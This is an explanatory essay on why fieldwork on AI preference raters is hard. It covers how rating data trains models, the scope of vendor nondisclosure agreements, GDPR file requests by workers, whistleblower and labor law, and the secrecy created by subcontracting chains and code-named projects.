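# Studying AI preference rating when nondisclosure agreements and vendor secrecy block fieldwork

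## What preference rating is and what an observer would need to see

Preference rating is paid work in which a person compares or scores an AI model's answers so that a company can train or test the model. The people who do it are called annotators, labelers, data workers, taskers, AI trainers, or raters. Companies use them for questions that have no checkable answer, which include most moral questions. A program can mark a sum right or wrong, but it can't mark advice to a grieving son that way. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook on this kind of training, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when they can't rely on correctness.

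Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable AI models. They hire raters directly or through vendors, which are outside firms that recruit and manage raters. Confidentiality contracts cover much of the work, and ethnographers, who study people by spending time among them, have almost never watched raters at work for these labs. Anyone who wants to know how raters handle moral questions therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, which is better for some parts of the work than for others.

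### One rating from start to finish

In an invented case, a woman writes to a chatbot that her father has dementia and asks every evening when her mother, who died two years ago, is coming home. She wants to know whether she should keep telling him the truth. The model produces two answers. Answer A recommends honesty and suggests gentle wording for breaking the news. Answer B recommends that she stop correcting him, ask him for stories about her mother, and let him believe his wife is out if that calms him.

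A rater sees the question and both answers on a screen. She also has the project's written instructions, called a rating guideline. One rule ranks truthful answers above merely helpful ones, and another calls for sensitivity to the user's situation. The two rules conflict here, and she has perhaps a few minutes to decide. She picks B, marks it "slightly better", and writes that hearing the news again makes him grieve again every night. The next day a reviewer opens the item, decides that B recommends deceiving a vulnerable man, and rejects her choice. Either she changes it to A or the item is dropped from the batch. In both cases, the lab trains on data that doesn't include her original judgment.

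Real projects look much like this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA commissioned. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and justified their choices in 10 to 50 words. Some projects require more of raters, as in Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a vendor's template in which an expert writes the question, ranks the model's answers by set criteria and explains the ranking at length.

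### How a choice changes a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters rank answers. If several raters ranked the same answers, the developers combine their rankings. The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make it more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

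The reward model turns comparisons into scores through a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores from the reward model each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices raters made. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without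 a reward model.

Very little of the rater's thinking remains in the training data. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* points out that even when raters use a graded scale, developers commonly reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In the dementia case, the word "slightly" and the sentence about grief would both be lost.

### Instruction, judgment, correction, use

A rating passes through four stages, and good evidence about one of them may reveal nothing about the next.

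The first stage is instruction, which covers what the guideline tells raters to do and any later rulings on how to read it. Guidelines can change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both instructions perfectly could have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders. The researchers also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the answer. Such changes aren't unusual. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for clients, warns that the workflow almost always changes during a project, often after the first few tasks.

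In the second stage, judgment, the rater decides. Survey researchers divide answering a question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response, and know that people skip steps. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, apply this to rating, where they expect repetition to make fatigue, boredom and confusion worse. A deeper worry is that the rater may have had no view until asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available, above all on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This large effect shows how much the result depends on whose answers are kept. It is weaker evidence that the inconsistent raters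 had no preferences beforehand, since someone who cares about both honesty and kindness might well choose differently on different days.

At the correction stage, reviewers or filters change, penalize or delete the decision. For the first *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, the vendor Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. For the 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings of each item. They dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This is a sensible way to clean data about code, but on moral questions it may delete the cases where thoughtful people differ.

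Correcting a rater's moral judgment can distort it or repair it, depending on the rater's role. Coyne separates three roles. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under "evidence", they help to establish a fact, such as whether an answer is false or whether a community would find it offensive. Under "authority", they have some standing to decide for themselves, as representatives of the public. The reviewer who overruled the rater on the dementia question acted properly if the rater's role was extension, but replaced the public's view with the company's if the lab had recruited the rater to represent the public. Coyne treats tests against the designers' own "gold" labels as a clear sign of extension. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar test in hiring. They favored candidates who agreed with the researchers about which texts were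 sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75%, so the pool leaned toward the researchers' views before the work began.

Use is what the lab does with the result, which may be nothing. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries, in which the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. For the data that does, he says in his lecture that the path from written specification to ratings to model behavior is largely unaudited. An outsider could therefore document a rating in full without knowing whether it affected a model.

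### Experts, written criteria and AI feedback

Human comparison used to be the main source of this training signal, but by 2026 it is one of several, and AI feedback has grown most. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that developers first argued about whether a model could replace human raters, then adopted the practice as the default. Cost explains much of the change. He estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI one less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, an early version from Anthropic, a model received a question, two answers and some principles, and chose the answer that fitted the principles better. People still supplied moral content by writing the principles.

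Written scoring criteria, or rubrics, spread from late 2024. A rubric for the dementia question might award points for acknowledging the father's distress and subtract points for presenting deception as having no downside. A model then grades each answer against the rubric, and the total serves as the reward. A model often writes the rubric too. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had stronger models draft criteria from reference answers in medicine and science, and found that scores matched human preferences more closely when humans guided the drafting. Fixed rubrics also become less useful as a model improves. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, drew new criteria from pairs of answers during training, which raised scores on standard tests by up to 8 percentage points compared with using human-written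 rubrics alone.

Comparison is still useful. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to evaluate AI-written legal work by comparison and by rubric. The researchers had prompted a model to produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, so they knew the intended order. Rankings from comparisons matched that order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. Rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150 and took more than twice as long. "Quality" here meant whatever the prompts induced, and legal drafting is quite different from ethics, but the result fits the idea that experts recognize things they could not have listed beforehand. Yang and colleagues also caution that once someone has combined many comparisons into a ranking, it is hard to recover the reasons behind it.

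People are still part of the process, and they are increasingly specialized. For the 2025 HelpSteer data, raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience to judge code. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring such people despite owning the strongest models, and take this as a sign of the specialists' value. Lambert reports that frontier labs treat human preference data as an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The mix of human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public, so even a good study of raters covers an unknown share of what shapes a model's moral behavior, and the person who writes the criteria may now matter as much as the person who picks A or B.

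### What watching adds to asking

Ethnography is the study of people through firsthand involvement in their lives or work. Ethnography Made Easy's *Understanding Ethnography*, a teaching text from the City University of New York, lists its tools as observation, interviews, fieldnotes and mapping, and describes the researcher as both an active participant and a passive observer. Ethnography is distinctive because the researcher can compare what people report in interviews with what they do.

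Suppose an interviewer asks the rater, a month later, how she handled the dementia question. She may truthfully answer that she followed the guideline. An ethnographer at the next desk might have seen her choose B within seconds, open the guideline, switch to A, and go back to B. After the rejection, the ethnographer might have heard a colleague tell her that reviewers turn down anything that looks like lying, then seen her pick the blunter answer to the next such question without finishing the other one. The written guideline would be unchanged, but she would now be applying her colleague's rule, and she may not remember learning it.

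Conversations of this kind settle much of what a guideline means in practice. Ouyang and colleagues resolved borderline cases by answering raters' questions in a shared chat room. A researcher who has the published instructions but not the chat can't see how those cases were decided. Workarounds are even harder to learn about by asking. The HelpSteer3 guideline forbids raters to copy AI-generated text, and both vendors took steps to stop them from using chatbots, so a rater who uses one anyway has good reason to hide it from an interviewer.

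Software can record some of this. Eckman and colleagues advise anyone who collects labels to record the time spent on each item, revisions and the rater's confidence. Such a log would show that a rater paused for forty seconds and switched from B to A, but not whether the pause came from moral doubt or a phone call. An observer could often tell, but people behave differently when watched, and the office she observes may not resemble others. From the rater's desk, she would see instruction, judgment and part of correction, but not the fourth stage, use, which happens inside the lab.

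### How much of the work is public

Developers who let anyone download their models seldom release the human preference data too. Lambert writes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he says "very few" do. He points to NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets in both, describing them in the textbook as the largest recent ones released for models and in the lecture as the best examples.

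HelpSteer3 does disclose a lot, including the guideline and the countries where its more than 6,400 raters lived. For the study of moral judgment it has two holes. NVIDIA's researchers filtered out unsafe material beforehand and told raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. One of their examples of a question to skip comes from a person who feels suicidal. The daughter's question about her father might never have received a rating at all. (Older data is thin here too. Of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, raters tagged about 1% as requests for a moral judgment, although a practical question like the daughter's can raise a moral issue without asking for one.)

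The other gap is the vendor's role. Raters managed by Scale AI tended to give firm verdicts, while the ratings from a second vendor, Translated, clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues had commissioned the data and written the guideline, but they still had to guess at the reason. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to judge more strongly, or that Translated's share of the questions was easier.

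## What nondisclosure agreements forbid and why raters fear them

The simplest way to learn why two vendors' raters judged so differently would be to ask them what training they had, but their contracts usually prevent them from answering. A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to reveal whatever the contract defines as confidential. It may be a separate document or a few paragraphs in a platform's terms of use. NDAs covering work for frontier labs seldom become public, but some vendors publish the terms their raters accept.

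### The clauses

Toloka, a Dutch company that recruits people through Mindrift and other platforms, has terms for its freelance raters that took effect in January 2026 (Toloka, 2026). Clause 12 covers "all information to which you obtain access" during the work, unless the public already has lawful access to it. The clause specifically names task guidelines and customers' identity. If the question about the father with dementia came through such a platform, the rater could not reveal the question, the rule that ranks truth above helpfulness, or the name of the lab.

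It is less clear whether she could explain why she chose answer B. The clause covers information she obtained through the work, and she did not obtain her opinion from Toloka, but she could hardly explain the choice without describing the question. HumanSignal, an American company with its own annotation platform, goes further. In its contractor terms, it claims ownership of any "ideas" and "know-how" that a contractor produces in connection with a task, and treats them all as confidential. Under a literal reading of those terms, the rater's remark about grief would belong to HumanSignal, as would any rule of thumb she worked out after the reviewer rejected her choice. A court might refuse to enforce the terms that far, but a rater has no way of knowing whether it would.

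When the client lab's name is secret, researchers cannot connect even a candid, detailed interview to a particular model.

The duty also lasts long after the work ends. Toloka's raters must keep silent for five years after the agreement ends or the account closes, whichever comes later, and must protect other people's personal data forever. A rater who finishes a six-week project and closes her account in December 2026 cannot describe its guidelines until December 2031. HumanSignal's contractors must return confidential material and delete their copies when the agreement ends, so anyone who interviews them later has to rely on their memory.

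The penalties are open-ended. Toloka can close the account of a rater who breaches confidentiality and doesn't remedy the breach. If a third party brings a claim because of the breach, the rater must cover Toloka's losses, including reasonable legal fees. A lab that found its guideline in a newspaper could bring such a claim, so in principle a freelancer could have to pay for a dispute between two companies. Toloka can also end the agreement for its own convenience, so a rater could lose her account over an interview that broke no rule. If a contractor shares task content, HumanSignal may withhold payment for the affected tasks, and it reserves the right to pursue other legal remedies.

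Toloka's raters in the United States also give up most of their access to the courts. A private arbitrator decides disputes about breach of contract and trade secrets, and raters cannot bring claims as a group. Arbitration seldom produces a public ruling, so if one rater persuaded an arbitrator that the confidentiality clause was too broad, other raters would probably never hear of it.

Most of the exceptions concern governments. Toloka's confidentiality clause allows disclosure to a public agency that requests information under applicable law. Its arbitration section says US raters may still file complaints with bodies such as the Department of Labor, but this assurance appears to qualify only that section. A rater who wants to report something before an agency asks must therefore work out for herself whether the confidentiality clause allows it. HumanSignal is clearer. Its contractors may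 contact any government agency without telling the company, and they may discuss their own pay. Neither company's confidentiality clause makes an exception for researchers, therapists or relatives.

### What raters believe they signed

Some vendors allow more than these clauses suggest. Mercor's guidance lets contractors talk about the platform, interviews, onboarding, management and the general type of work they did, but forbids them to share screenshots, give specific examples or discuss its clients. A Mercor contractor could probably tell a sociologist that she compares answers to personal questions and thinks her managers are too strict, but she could not show the sociologist any of the items. HumanSignal is stricter. In its help pages, it forbids sharing "any project details", even after a project ends.

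Workers describe their NDAs as close to a total ban on discussing their work. In *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), of the labor-rights group Equidem, quote a young Kenyan data labeler, Onyango, who feels he can tell his family nothing. A leader of Kenya's Data Labelers Association told them that workers arrive "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". Most of the workers Equidem approached in Colombia and Kenya declined to talk, and local organizers blamed the NDAs. That explanation is secondhand, and some workers may have been busy, exhausted or wary of outsiders. Equidem also campaigns for narrower NDAs, but the fear is still well attested, because organizers and former workers describe it independently of the refusals.

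Onyango may be right about parts of his contract. Toloka's clause bars disclosure to anyone without legal access to the information, which includes a rater's mother. But on any ordinary reading, the clause would not stop a rater from telling her mother that she was tired or upset. The silence Equidem describes extends even to such feelings, well beyond what a company would need to enforce.

A rater who reads her contract correctly may still refuse an interview. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns $1,500 a month and sees a 3% chance that an interview would lose her six months of work. Her expected loss is 0.03 × $9,000, or $270, which is probably more than the interview pays. That loss is the same whether or not the interview would breach the NDA, because it depends on how she thinks the vendor might react. A definition of confidential information that begins with "all information"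 leaves her unsure how the vendor would react to almost anything she says. She can't easily ask, because asking would alert the vendor. On platforms that log screenshots and keystrokes, she may also wonder what else the company can see.

A rater's uncertainty grows if she has no copy of the agreement. Mercor lets contractors read its confidentiality agreement before they sign it and download it later, though it will not change any of the clauses. Outsourcing companies have sometimes been less open, and one group of workers had to invoke European law to find out what they had signed.

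### Using European law to recover the contracts

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former content moderators request their own files for *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026). Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Three had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, a multinational outsourcing company based in Paris. The other two had worked for Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in the Netherlands. The study lists the two Sama workers under Nigeria, but their NDAs name Sama's Kenyan companies and their files include work permits, so they were probably Nigerians working in Kenya.

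The team used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, normally within a month. The team argued that the law covered African workers' files because the two companies had operations in Europe.

Each worker first listed the data they remembered the company collecting. A data-protection officer from PersonalData.IO, the Swiss organization behind the project, helped draft the requests, and the workers sent them in their own names. They first asked whether the company held any data about them. Once it confirmed that it did, they asked for specific categories, then followed up as many as three times, invoking their fundamental rights in the last letter. The exchange ran from November 2024 to March 2025. A sociologist then went through the files with each worker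 separately, and the group compared the documents with their own experience.

Both companies replied at first that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR did not, then partly complied. Four of the five workers received a contract or a letter of appointment, but the fifth, at Teleperformance, received neither. The two from Sama also received their NDAs, which nobody had given them when they were hired.

The companies obstructed the requests. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and offered payslips through a portal that two of the former employees could no longer access. It told one worker that Kenyan law required it to keep employment data for five years, but told another that it had deleted appraisals, training records and computer logs. Sama removed a performance rating from one worker's file. It also sent that worker an NDA without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11, including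 one that extends the duty of silence for five years and one that lets Sama seek a court order against the worker. The worker received the full text only after a second request.

Sama's definition of confidential information covers facts about employees and anything related to the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that this definition stops workers from discussing their hours, tasks and performance standards, and that the NDA serves mainly to control labor. They have a stake in that reading, since all five moderators are union members and co-authors of the study. But the clauses support it, because a company that wanted only to protect a client's secrets would not need to cover its own staff's working hours.

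For preference raters, the study is better evidence about method than about contracts. Two NDAs from one company cannot show what a rater for Anthropic or Google signs, although their breadth and five-year term closely match Toloka's. The method should work at least as well against Toloka, because its registration in the Netherlands gives a rater in any country a firmer claim than the moderators had against Sama. Against an American vendor, a rater's claim depends largely on where the rater lives. Mercor acknowledges access rights for people within the European Union, which helps a rater in Berlin more than one in Nairobi. The company in the study gave a partial reply under pressure, but no court has tested the team's argument in these cases.

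The record of her decisions would be the most useful thing for a rater to request. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's failed exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, but the exam questions are not. By analogy, a rater might obtain her choices, her written reasons and the reviewer's corrections, but not the guideline or the prompts. These records would still be valuable evidence, because they would show her judgments alongside the reviewer's corrections. The analogy is untested, and companies can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets.

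Teleperformance told one of the moderators that it deletes many records 12 or 20 months after a worker leaves, so current raters would gain the most from requesting their files, though they also risk the most. Even in Europe, an employer may ignore the request. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, studied ten EU countries and found weak workplace enforcement in all of them, with unanswered access requests among the typical cases. A rater who does get her file is still bound by her NDA. She has a right to read the documents, but she may need a lawyer before she shows them to a researcher.

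### Whom the law protects

Several laws limit what an NDA can forbid, but they are meant for people who report wrongdoing or organize at work. A rater who explains a moral judgment to an academic is usually doing neither.

American labor law comes closest to protecting a rater who gives an interview. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and conditions with one another, and often with outsiders, even if their contracts forbid it. The act could cover an interview that was part of a shared effort to improve conditions. But it excludes independent contractors, which is how both Toloka and HumanSignal classify their raters. It also doesn't protect raters who live and work in Kenya or the Philippines.

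Lawsuits may turn some American contractors into employees. Clarkson Law Firm filed class actions against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that both misclassified workers as contractors. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports a similar claim against Mercor involving more than 30,000 people. The Clarkson suits rely on California law, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the worker is free from its control.

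A win there could matter to researchers because Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code stops employers from forbidding employees to disclose working conditions to anyone, including academics. The section doesn't permit employees to reveal trade secrets, so an employee could describe an overbearing reviewer but perhaps not the rule the reviewer applied. A California ruling also would not settle who is an employee under federal labor law, which has its own test.

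Other American protections depend on who is told or what the disclosure is about. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which HumanSignal restates in its terms, gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers contractors, but not when they talk to an academic. The Speak Out Act of 2022 blocks enforcement of NDAs signed before a dispute over sexual harassment or assault arose, but it protects almost nothing a rater might say about rating itself.

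The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including the self-employed and those who work for subcontractors and suppliers, as well as employees. To be protected, they must report a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields, normally to their organization or a public authority. The directive protects public disclosure only under further conditions, such as an earlier report that went unanswered or an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to the list, from August 2026 on its original timetable. A rater with evidence of an illegal practice might qualify for protection, but thinking a guideline is too hard on white lies would not be enough.

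Newer AI laws have concentrated on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the danger of critical safety incidents, which leaves out raters who work for vendors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would cover independent contractors and prevent contracts from waiving its protections, but it too concerns reports to officials, to Congress or inside the company. None of these rules was drafted with research in mind, so an ethnographer who promises to hide a rater's name still cannot promise her immunity. The rules change quickly, and anyone planning interviews should check the current text.

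### What the companies have to lose

AI companies have real reasons for secrecy, most obviously competition. A guideline records what a lab has learned about getting useful judgments out of people, and a rival could copy it quickly. Vendors also guard what they know about their customers. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that a former Scale AI executive took more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, to Mercor. The allegation concerns an executive, who had access to far more than a rater sees on her screen.

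Users have an interest in secrecy as well. Prompts can come from real conversations, and someone who tells a chatbot about her father's dementia would not want a stranger to repeat it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies' reviewers read conversations without users' consent. Their complaint supports keeping what users write strictly confidential, but it also counts against keeping the review itself secret, since they say OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were.

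The third reason for secrecy is to protect the quality of the data. If someone posts the "gold" labels that developers use to test raters, other raters can pass the tests without thinking. HumanSignal forbids contractors to share answers partly for this reason. Researchers should want the rule to hold, because if answers leaked, they could not tell a rater's moral judgment from a memorized answer.

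A 2026 breach at Mercor tested some of these fears. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes on March 27. Mercor lost about four terabytes of data, according to an account based on court filings and the hackers' own claims. The stolen data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

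The labs also worried that one theft could expose the labeling protocols and training strategies of several rivals at once, because Mercor had worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation.

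Meta's reaction is fair evidence that it considers these methods valuable, although it gave no public explanation and may also have worried about the vendor's general security. It is not publicly known whether any competitor obtained a protocol or profited from one. The breach is much weaker support for NDAs as broad as Toloka's or Sama's, because the data was stolen through a software library, and a rater's promise of silence could not have prevented that. But one theft by another route can't show that NDAs are useless, since any leaks they did prevent would not be visible.

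The breach also exposed the data of raters who had promised to protect the clients' secrets. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports at least seven class actions, which allege that the stolen material included recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want NDAs to keep protecting proprietary data but leave workers free to discuss their conditions, join unions and speak to a therapist. This would meet much of the companies' case for secrecy. A narrow clause could cover users' messages, hidden test items and the client's current methods, but let a rater say how fast she must work, how often reviewers overrule her and whether she agrees with them. It could also expire sooner. Guidelines often change within a single project, so five years of silence about an old one is hard to justify on competitive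 grounds.

The rating guideline is harder to classify, because a rule that truth outranks kindness is both part of a lab's training method and a condition of the rater's work. A right to discuss working conditions might therefore still leave the guideline secret, although it is the document researchers most need. Without it, they can't tell whether a rater was using her own judgment or following instructions. NVIDIA published its HelpSteer3 guideline, but it makes most of its money from chips and has less to lose from publishing than a lab whose income depends on its models.

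## How subcontracting and remote platforms remove the field site

Even if every rater were free to talk, an ethnographer would still need somewhere to watch them work. The lab that uses the ratings often doesn't employ the raters. The company that pays them may have promised not to name the lab, and many raters work alone at home on projects that last a few weeks.

### From the lab to the rater

Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, keeps its raters legally separate from its own staff. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for staff and job applicants excludes people who do tasks as independent contractors of Smart Ecosystem, Inc. or its subsidiaries. Scale AI's separate *Privacy Policy* for contributors lists Smart Ecosystem as an affiliate and Outlier as one of the platforms. A freelancer may therefore see Outlier's name on her screen, contract with Smart Ecosystem, and produce ratings that Scale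 sells to a lab.

Outsourcing companies such as Sama are organized differently. Sama's head office in San Francisco deals with the client, and its Nairobi office hires workers and gives them desks. This is much better for an ethnographer because the workers are in one building, though she still needs permission to enter.

The table shows who usually knows what along the subcontracting chain. Contracts between labs and vendors seldom become public, so the table is reconstructed from vendors' terms, published projects and news reports, and individual projects will differ from it.

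| Link | Knows the client? | Has the guideline? | Sees the rater's decisions? | Could let a researcher in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | It is the client | Yes, and often wrote it | Yes, but perhaps only after correction | Yes, but needs the vendor to reach the raters |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes, perhaps with its own additions | Yes, including reviewers' changes | Probably only if the lab agrees |
| Subsidiary platform or local office | Managers probably do | Yes | Yes, and sometimes her screen | Only with approval from above |
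| Rater | Often not | While she is on the project | Her own, and some reviewers' comments | She can talk, but risks her account |

An ethnographer who wanted to watch someone rate the question about the father with dementia would probably need permission from both the lab and the vendor. The vendor has little reason to ask the lab on her behalf. Margarida Silva mapped the industry for the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a Dutch nonprofit. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, she reports that a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. A manager who let the ethnographer in would risk that income for a study that doesn't benefit the company. Secrecy is also part of what vendors sell. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data-labeling vendors to its customers, and Silva found that Amazon checks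 whether those vendors' employees sign NDAs.

The lab can say that the raters aren't its workers. When data workers sued, Google and Meta both rejected responsibility as employers and pointed to their vendors. A researcher can thus be turned away by both the lab and the vendor, with each referring her to the other.

### Code names

Vendors commonly advertise a project under a nickname and leave out the client. Tatiana Dias, a Brazilian journalist, spent a year in 2023 and 2024 mapping the platforms that offer this work. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) describes how "Spoofy Doo", a project on the TELUS platform, paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. She never learned who wanted the videos. Google is one of TELUS's biggest clients, but that doesn't show that it commissioned them.

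Spoofy Doo collected videos rather than preferences, but the same kinds of company run rating projects and have the same reason to use code names. A list of a lab's projects, with real names and purposes, would show competitors what the lab was trying to improve. A code name lets the vendor recruit hundreds of people in public without revealing that information.

Raters can be badly wrong about whom they work for. Dias cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation which found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. Appen, a large Australian vendor, was one of the suppliers to the secret unit involved.

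Code names also make interviews harder to interpret. Suppose 20 raters describe projects under six nicknames, and half say reviewers punish white lies while the other half say reviewers allow them. The researcher can't tell whether two labs have different rules or one lab changed its rules. She also can't tell whether the six nicknames refer to six projects, since a vendor could give one project several names. She may count the same guideline six times and mistake it for an industry-wide pattern.

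Not knowing who the client is can affect a rater's judgment. Advice to let the father believe his wife is out may seem reasonable from a chatbot that a tired daughter consults at home, but it looks more serious in a product for nurses, who have professional duties about deception. A rater who doesn't know where the model will be used has to imagine a setting, and two raters may disagree because they imagined different ones.

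### Mapping the vendors from outside

SOMO's map, published in March 2026, covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva worked entirely from public material, such as news reports, union statements and the companies' own publications, and found at least 30 firms that supply the five companies with data work. Amazon had the most suppliers, with 18, followed by Google and Microsoft with 15 each.

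Those three counts add up to 48 links among 30 suppliers. Since no supplier can have more than three links, at least nine must work for more than one company. Dias, drawing on the same map, reports that Appen supplied every company in it except Google, which had ended its contract. The vendor is therefore a poor guide to the client. A rater who says she works through Appen could be rating for any of four companies on the map, or for one that isn't on it.

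Silva calls the map "likely incomplete", and there are good reasons to agree. The business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labeling. Scale AI replied to SOMO's questions but did not confirm that it works for Amazon. Vendors are also more likely to appear in public sources if they have had a strike, a lawsuit or a leak, so a vendor with contented raters and little publicity could easily be missing.

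The map is also of limited use for studying moral judgment because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots are among the most widely used. It covers data work of every kind, including labeling for self-driving cars, so a link between Google and a vendor doesn't show that anyone at the vendor compares chatbot answers. Silva warns that much of the work happens outside the United States, even though 20 of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters there. An ethnographer could use the map to choose which companies to contact, but she would still have to find the raters.

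### What developers disclose

Developers could fill these gaps in a paragraph, but mostly don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a scorecard for companies that build large general-purpose models. Its researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Three questions cover the data that people produce for a model: its five largest sources, the instructions the developer gives, and the workers' pay, location and protections. A developer can earn the point for labor practices even by disclosing that it doesn't know them.

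Anthropic scored zero on all three questions for Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's file on the company, quotes Anthropic's public statement that it uses "data work platforms" to engage people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So people outside the company compare Claude's answers, or did at the time. Anthropic adds that its human data comes from internal teams and various vendors, and that further details are proprietary.

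Two of those zeros are for items Anthropic had partly disclosed. It had published rating instructions in earlier research, but the scorers couldn't tell whether it still used them. It had also published wellbeing standards for crowd-work vendors, but not what the workers earn. The scores measure disclosure, not how Anthropic treats its raters. They also describe a model from 2025, and the company may have changed its vendors since.

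According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports to the index, while the index's researchers compiled Anthropic's. Silva notes that Amazon, Google and Meta still refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they used.

Disclosure has worsened at two of the companies that matter most here. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that, among the six companies scored every year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. The ranking covers many topics besides raters, but it gives little reason to expect the companies to volunteer a list of vendors.

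### Watching someone who works alone

An ethnographer who finds a rater may still have no shared workplace to observe. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* introduces John, who lived in Brighton and was about to start a PhD in literature when he saw an Outlier advertisement in December 2024. An ethnographer could visit him, but she would see only one man at a laptop. She might have to visit ten cities to observe ten raters.

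She would also miss most of the conversations in which raters learn what reviewers will accept. Remote raters talk in private groups or in the vendor's chat channels, which a researcher can't enter without an account. Under Appen's terms, workers must not discuss confidential information in outside groups, but many workers use such groups. Dias joined groups where workers ask each other for help with tasks, and says she couldn't have done her investigation otherwise.

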